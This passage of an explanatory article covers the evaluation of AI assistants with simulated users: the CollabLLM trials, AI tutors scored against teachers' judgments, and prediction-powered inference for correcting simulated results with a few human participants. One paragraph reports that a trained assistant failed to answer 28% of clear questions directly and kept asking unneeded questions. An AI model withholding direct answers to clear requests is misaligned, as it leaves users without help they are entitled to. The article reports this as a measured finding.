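They then asked 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write a document over at least eight exchanges. Each person used one of three assistants: the original, the original with a prompt telling it to ask questions, or the trained one. Of those who used the trained assistant, 56.9% gave their document a top score of 9 or 10, compared with 39.3% of those who used the original. The trained assistant was also highly engaging to 63.8% of its users, compared with 42.6% for the original. People finished 10.4% faster with the trained assistant than with the original.

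The prompt alone didn't achieve this. People took longest with the prompted assistant, and one complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over".

The 17.6% increase in satisfaction that the paper reports is a difference in percentage points, since it matches the difference between the two assistants' shares of top scores for the document (56.9% minus 39.3%). The published percentages fit groups of 58 and 61 people, which gives a margin of error of about plus or minus 18 points, so chance could barely explain the difference. The 21-point difference in engagement is a little less likely to be chance. If a score of 8 also counts as a success, the two assistants' success rates are close, at 91.4% and 88.5%.

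### What could reconcile the two trials

The different results may come from the rewards. *CollabLLM* directly rewarded engaging with the user and keeping conversations short, while Suh and colleagues rewarded general helpfulness. An assistant could learn to ask useful questions from *CollabLLM*'s reward even if the simulated user who answers them isn't realistic. The writing task and the simulator's prompt don't explain the difference, because Suh and colleagues adapted both from *CollabLLM*.

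*Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations*, a commentary on *CollabLLM*, notes that the real users in the study wrote shorter, more fragmented sentences than the simulated users, changed direction unexpectedly and expressed more emotion.

The studies also used different assistant models. Wu and colleagues prepared theirs, a Llama model, using 500 training conversations per task in which the much stronger GPT-4o played the assistant. Because the Llama model learned from GPT-4o's best replies, it might have improved for people even without a good simulator.

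The two trials also measured different things. *CollabLLM*'s participants used one assistant throughout, so they could experience the benefit of a good question several messages later. In the later trial, both assistants received the whole conversation so far. If one asked a good question and the participant chose that reply, the other could use the answer too. Side-by-side comparison therefore tends to undervalue an assistant that asks questions.

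But *CollabLLM*'s instructions may have favoured such an assistant. Participants were told to share their notes gradually and to answer the assistant's questions, which is roughly how the simulator was prompted to behave. They also couldn't leave before the eighth exchange.

Ordinary users might be less patient with unnecessary questions than the participants were, because they can close the window, while participants had to stay for eight exchanges. On a separate set of questions about short stories, the trained assistant asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% for the original, but it also failed to answer 28% of the clear ones directly, up from 10%.

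The results may not conflict. The later trial does not rule out a small benefit from the role-playing simulator, and the earlier trial's estimate is imprecise enough that the benefit there may also have been small. *CollabLLM* also used only one simulator, so a fine-tuned one might have trained an even better assistant. Researchers could settle the question by training the same starting model with each combination of the two rewards and the two kinds of simulator, then having people use each of the four resulting assistants for whole conversations.

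### Tutors and simulated students

Developers still report gains without such trials. When the AI company humans& presented its Ampersand models in October 2026, it reported gains with simulated users or an AI student, but no measured outcomes for people. Such gains may be real, but the two trials show that the size of a gain in simulation is a poor predictor of its size for people.

An AI student is a particularly doubtful stand-in because, like the simulated patients in the medical study, it may already have learned the material. It may answer correctly after a hint that would leave a child confused, so a tutor trained with it could learn to give too little help. An agreeable AI student could instead teach the tutor to give too much help, by rewarding it for explaining everything.

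*TutorMoments-Preview*, from the Allen Institute for AI, tests AI tutors against teachers' judgments of real lessons. Experienced maths teachers read transcripts of tutoring sessions and picked out 520 moments when the tutor faced a choice. In half of them, most of the teachers thought the student needed scaffolding, meaning support that makes the problem more accessible. In the other half, most thought the tutor should push for rigour by asking the student to think harder. A language model takes over as the tutor at each moment.

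The tutor gets one score for moments that call for support and another for moments that call for a push. Each score is the share of those moments in which it did what was called for without giving too much support. The overall score is the average of the two, so a tutor that always offers support can score at most 0.5, because it fails every moment that calls for a push.

When prompted only to tutor well, models tend to help too much and rarely push students to think more deeply. A second prompt, which explains the choice between support and rigour, raises every model's scores. Part of the problem is therefore the models' default behaviour rather than a lack of ability.

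The human tutors in the transcripts scored 0.458 for scaffolding and 0.182 for rigour, an average of 0.32. Ai2 warns that these scores don't represent good practice or even a typical lesson, because the teachers deliberately picked moments when the tutoring could have gone better. A model that scores higher therefore isn't necessarily a better tutor than a person.

The test is a useful check on a tutor trained with simulated students, because the situations and the standard both come from people. But it scores the tutor's choices and doesn't measure how much students learn. To find out whether the training helps students learn more, researchers would have to randomly assign them to the version of the tutor from before or after that training, then test them later without its help.

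## How can a study combine simulated users with a small number of people?

A developer can run every task with simulated users, have people do a random subset of the tasks, and use the difference between the human and simulated results on that subset to correct the overall simulated result. The corrected estimate is right on average, or very nearly so, however bad the simulator is. A better simulator reduces the number of people needed, but most of the reductions measured so far are small.

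### The correction

In an invented example, a benchmark has 165 tasks, and people do 55 of them, chosen at random. On those 55, the assistant succeeds 62% of the time with people and 74% of the time with simulated users. On the other 110, it succeeds 76% of the time with simulated users. The simplest correction is to subtract the 12-point gap from 76%, which gives an estimated 64% success rate with people on those 110 tasks.

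That correction relies heavily on the simulator, even if it is poor at predicting which tasks people fail. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method for combining a few real measurements with many predictions, originally worked this way. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight, λ, that controls how much the predictions count:

Estimate = λ × (simulated mean on the other tasks) + mean of (human − λ × simulated) on the subset

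With λ = 1 the estimate is 64%, as before. With λ = 0 it is the human result alone, 62%. With λ = 0.5 it is 0.5 × 76 + (62 − 0.5 × 74) = 63%.

Rearranging the formula makes it clearer what the simulator contributes:

Estimate = human mean + λ × (simulated mean on the other tasks − simulated mean on the subset)

The method uses the simulator only to estimate whether the tasks people got were easier or harder than the rest. Here they were two points harder, so the estimate rises slightly from 62%. If the simulator scores every task 20 points too high, this does not change the estimate, because the error is in both simulated means and cancels out.

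### How many people it saves

If people do n tasks and only simulated users do the other N, the variance of the estimate is:

Variance = λ² × Var(simulated) / N + Var(human − λ × simulated) / n

The λ that makes this smallest is Cov(human, simulated) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(simulated)), where Cov is the covariance. With that λ, the variance is 1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N) times what it would be with the human sample alone. Here ρ is the correlation between human and simulated results across tasks. When N is much larger than n, this is close to 1 − ρ²:

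| Correlation (ρ) | Variance, compared with people alone | People needed to match 100 people alone | People saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 91% | 91 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 36% | 36 | 64 |

Estimating a success rate near 60% with a margin of error of five percentage points takes about 370 human conversations, each on a different task. A simulator whose results have a correlation of 0.3 with the human results would reduce that to about 336, and one with a correlation of 0.8 would reduce it to about 133.

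The savings are smaller on a small benchmark. If people do 55 of the 165 tasks, n/N is 55/110, or 0.5, and the savings for the two correlations are 6% and 43% instead of 9% and 64%. This calculation treats the 165 tasks as a sample of the many similar tasks an assistant might face.

A correlation of 0.8 is also hard to reach when one person does each task and either succeeds or fails. Suppose people succeed 40% of the time on half the tasks and 80% of the time on the other half. Even a simulator with exactly those success rates can't predict which people will fail. With one simulated run per task, the correlation is only 0.17 and the saving 3%. Averaging ten runs per task raises the saving to 11%, and averaging a very large number raises it to 17%. Saving more would require information about the person as well as the task. In *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, Arbour,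 Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026) recommend using predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions, and averaging several runs is one way to get them.

A badly chosen λ can make the estimate less precise than one from people alone. If human and simulated results vary equally and their correlation is 0.3, setting λ to 1 gives 2 × (1 − 0.3) = 1.4 times the variance of people alone. Arbour and colleagues point out that, with equal variances, this full correction helps only if the correlation is above 0.5. In large samples, the best λ never gives a worse estimate than people alone. In small samples, having to estimate λ adds to the variance. With 20 people it adds roughly 6%, which would use up most of the gain from a correlation of 0.3.

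### Savings in surveys and experiments

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on three questions from American surveys: what people had eaten in the past day, whether they lived better than their parents had at the same age, and how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. Language models answered in place of the respondents, and real answers from 100 people provided the correction.

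Before correction, the simulated averages were wrong by 35 to 86%, depending on how the researchers had prompted or trained the models. With λ tuned to the data, the error fell to between 3 and 5%. Most of that improvement came from the 100 people, whose answers alone would also have given an unbiased average. The simulation added only as much precision as 1 to 7 more people would have, or 14 in the best case. Gains of that size imply correlations of about 0.1 to 0.35 between the simulated and human answers. With λ fixed at 1, the combined estimate was only as precise as one from 57 to 68 people without simulation.

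Arbour and colleagues added AI predictions to the analysis of survey experiments, a test of marketing emails and a large experiment on a technology platform. They describe the gains as "real if modest", and larger when the data included a lot of text. When the data were in neat tables, ordinary statistical models could predict as well as a language model or better. Developers of assistants could similarly compare a simulator with a simple measure, such as the number of database changes a task requires. If that measure predicts human failures as well as the simulator does, the simulator doesn't reduce the number of people the study needs.

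*Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (Benomar, Al Marjani and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger reduction in the number of people needed. The researchers used language models to predict how individual users would rate films, jokes, music and books, based on each user's history, and then tested which of two items people preferred. The corrected tests needed up to 30% fewer people. With five simulated users for each real one, as in their experiments, the basic method would need a correlation of about 0.6 to achieve the same reduction. They also tried a cruder approach that uses only the predicted winner and requires less evidence to confirm that item than the other. This helped with films, where the predictions were accurate, but could make the test worse with jokes, where they were noisy.

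None of these experiments involved whole conversations with an assistant, but earlier results give a rough idea of what to expect. In the tutoring and writing study by Dou and colleagues, simulated and human ratings of single conversations had correlations of 0.36 and 0.33, which would reduce the number of people needed by about 13% and 11%. These estimates may be optimistic, because the simulator's user profiles came from the conversations it was predicting. On τ-bench, Kantharuban and Mueller paired human conversations with single simulated ones, which predicted success little better than chance. That suggests a correlation of about 0.1 at most and a reduction of about 1%, though averaging several runs per task would probably help.

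### Comparing two assistants

A developer who wants to know which of two assistants is better can have people try both on the same tasks, with a different person each time so that the task is new to them. The method then works on the differences. Each human result becomes A's result minus B's on the same task, each simulated result does too, and ρ is the correlation between the two sets of differences. This can be very low even when the simulator predicts each assistant's results well, as in this invented example of success rates on four tasks:

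| Task | A with people | B with people | Difference | A in simulation | B in simulation | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 10 | 95% | 85% | 10 |
| 2 | 70% | 70% | 0 | 80% | 75% | 5 |
| 3 | 50% | 30% | 20 | 60% | 55% | 5 |
| 4 | 30% | 20% | 10 | 45% | 45% | 0 |

For each assistant separately, the correlation between human and simulated results is above 0.99, because the simulator can predict which tasks are hard. For the differences between the two assistants, the correlation is exactly 0, so the simulator doesn't reduce the number of people needed to compare them. Using the same tasks for both assistants already removes the effect of task difficulty, which was all this simulator could predict.

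If people instead do separate random sets of tasks with each assistant, task difficulty still matters. Each assistant gets its own λ and correction, and the variance of its result falls according to its own correlation. With success rates near 60%, this design needs about 1,500 human conversations per assistant for an 80% chance of detecting a true five-point difference. A correlation of 0.3 for both assistants reduces that only to about 1,370.

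A simulator can rank assistants correctly overall and still barely reduce the number of people a study needs. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, simulated users got the overall order right, but their individual rankings barely agreed with those of the people they represented (an average Kendall's τ of 0.11). If human and simulated preferences between two assistants were correlated that weakly, the method would reduce the number of people needed to confirm the order by about 1%.

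### When a correction doesn't carry over

The method assumes that the tasks people do are typical of the rest. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, the simulated success rate was 31 points too low on the hardest tasks. A correction based on those tasks alone would have raised the overall simulated rate from 50% to 81%, although the rate with people was 45%. A developer can deliberately include easy and hard tasks, but should choose tasks at random within each difficulty level and weight the levels by their share of the benchmark.

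A correction based on one group of people can also fail for another. In the same study, speakers of Standard American English succeeded about as often as simulated users, so a correction based on them would be less than one point. With that correction, the simulation would still overestimate the success rate of speakers of African American Vernacular English by about 11 points. Krsteski and colleagues found a similar problem when they used one correction for everybody in the diet survey. The error fell from 13.9% to 8.7% for men but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women.

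Even within one group, the right correction depends on the mix of customers. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with real ones in sales conversations at a Chinese matchmaking service, where 793 of 2,790 customers paid. The simulator made non-buyers in general, not just a few extreme cases, seem more engaged than they were. Suppose this adds ten points to a measure of interest for non-buyers and nothing for buyers. A human sample with equal numbers of each would give a correction of five points, but the right correction for the service's actual customers would be about seven.

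Changing the assistant is riskier still. If a simulator is biased towards one assistant, as in the test by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, a correction measured on any other assistant will not remove that bias. A developer who releases a new version therefore needs some new conversations with people, even if the simulator and tasks stay the same.

Some corrections measured in one group of people also reduce the error of simulated answers for another. Zerhoudi measured the average error of simulated answers to each survey question in seven countries, then subtracted it from the simulated answers for five other countries. The average error in those five countries fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points, whereas corrections from unrelated questions raised it to 24.6. The correction reduced error by 12.3 points for the third of questions where the error had been most consistent across the first seven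 countries, and by 1.9 points for the third where it had been least consistent. Before reusing a correction, a developer should check that it is about the same in several groups where human results exist.

Researchers can use disagreement among simulators to choose additional tasks to test with people. When Zerhoudi set aside the 20% of comparisons between countries on which six simulators disagreed most, the share of clearly wrong results among those that could be judged fell from 63.7% to 54.8%. That is still more than half, so a study needs the human check even where simulators agree. Tasks chosen for disagreement aren't a random sample, so a study should keep them separate from the subset used for the correction.

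### What a study should report

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare assistants broadly, then having people do a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and includes easy and hard ones. The study should report whether the ranking and main conclusions stay the same with people. Seshadri and colleagues recommend using several simulators, because changing the simulator alone moved one assistant's success rate by nine points. If results differ that much, readers can see that a single figure would have been misleading.

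Zhou and colleagues also want separate figures for the simulated users' behaviour, the assistant's success rate and the users' ratings. The results of Zhou, Hsu and colleagues support this, because none of their six simulators was best at all three tasks: ranking assistants, matching users' overall behaviour and simulating individual users faithfully.

Both τ-bench studies suggest that it matters who the human participants are. Reporting only the number of participants hides differences like the one between the two American dialect groups. Knowing the participants' language, age, experience with AI and how they were recruited helps readers judge whether the correction applies to the assistant's actual users. The report should also state whether participants were following a script or had a real need.

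Human conversations used to train a simulator or adjust its prompt should not also be used to measure its errors. A simulator will usually predict a conversation it has learned from better than a new conversation, so its errors will look too small and the correction will be too weak. Researchers therefore have to divide limited human data between training and correction. With 1,000 human answers to the diet survey, Krsteski and colleagues got the lowest error by using 20% to train the model and 80% for the correction. Using more for training could increase precision, but the error was larger and the results less certain.

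A study that uses prediction-powered inference should also report the result from people alone beside the combined result, along with λ, the correlation and the number of people. If λ is close to zero, the simulated conversations contributed almost nothing to the estimate, however many there were.
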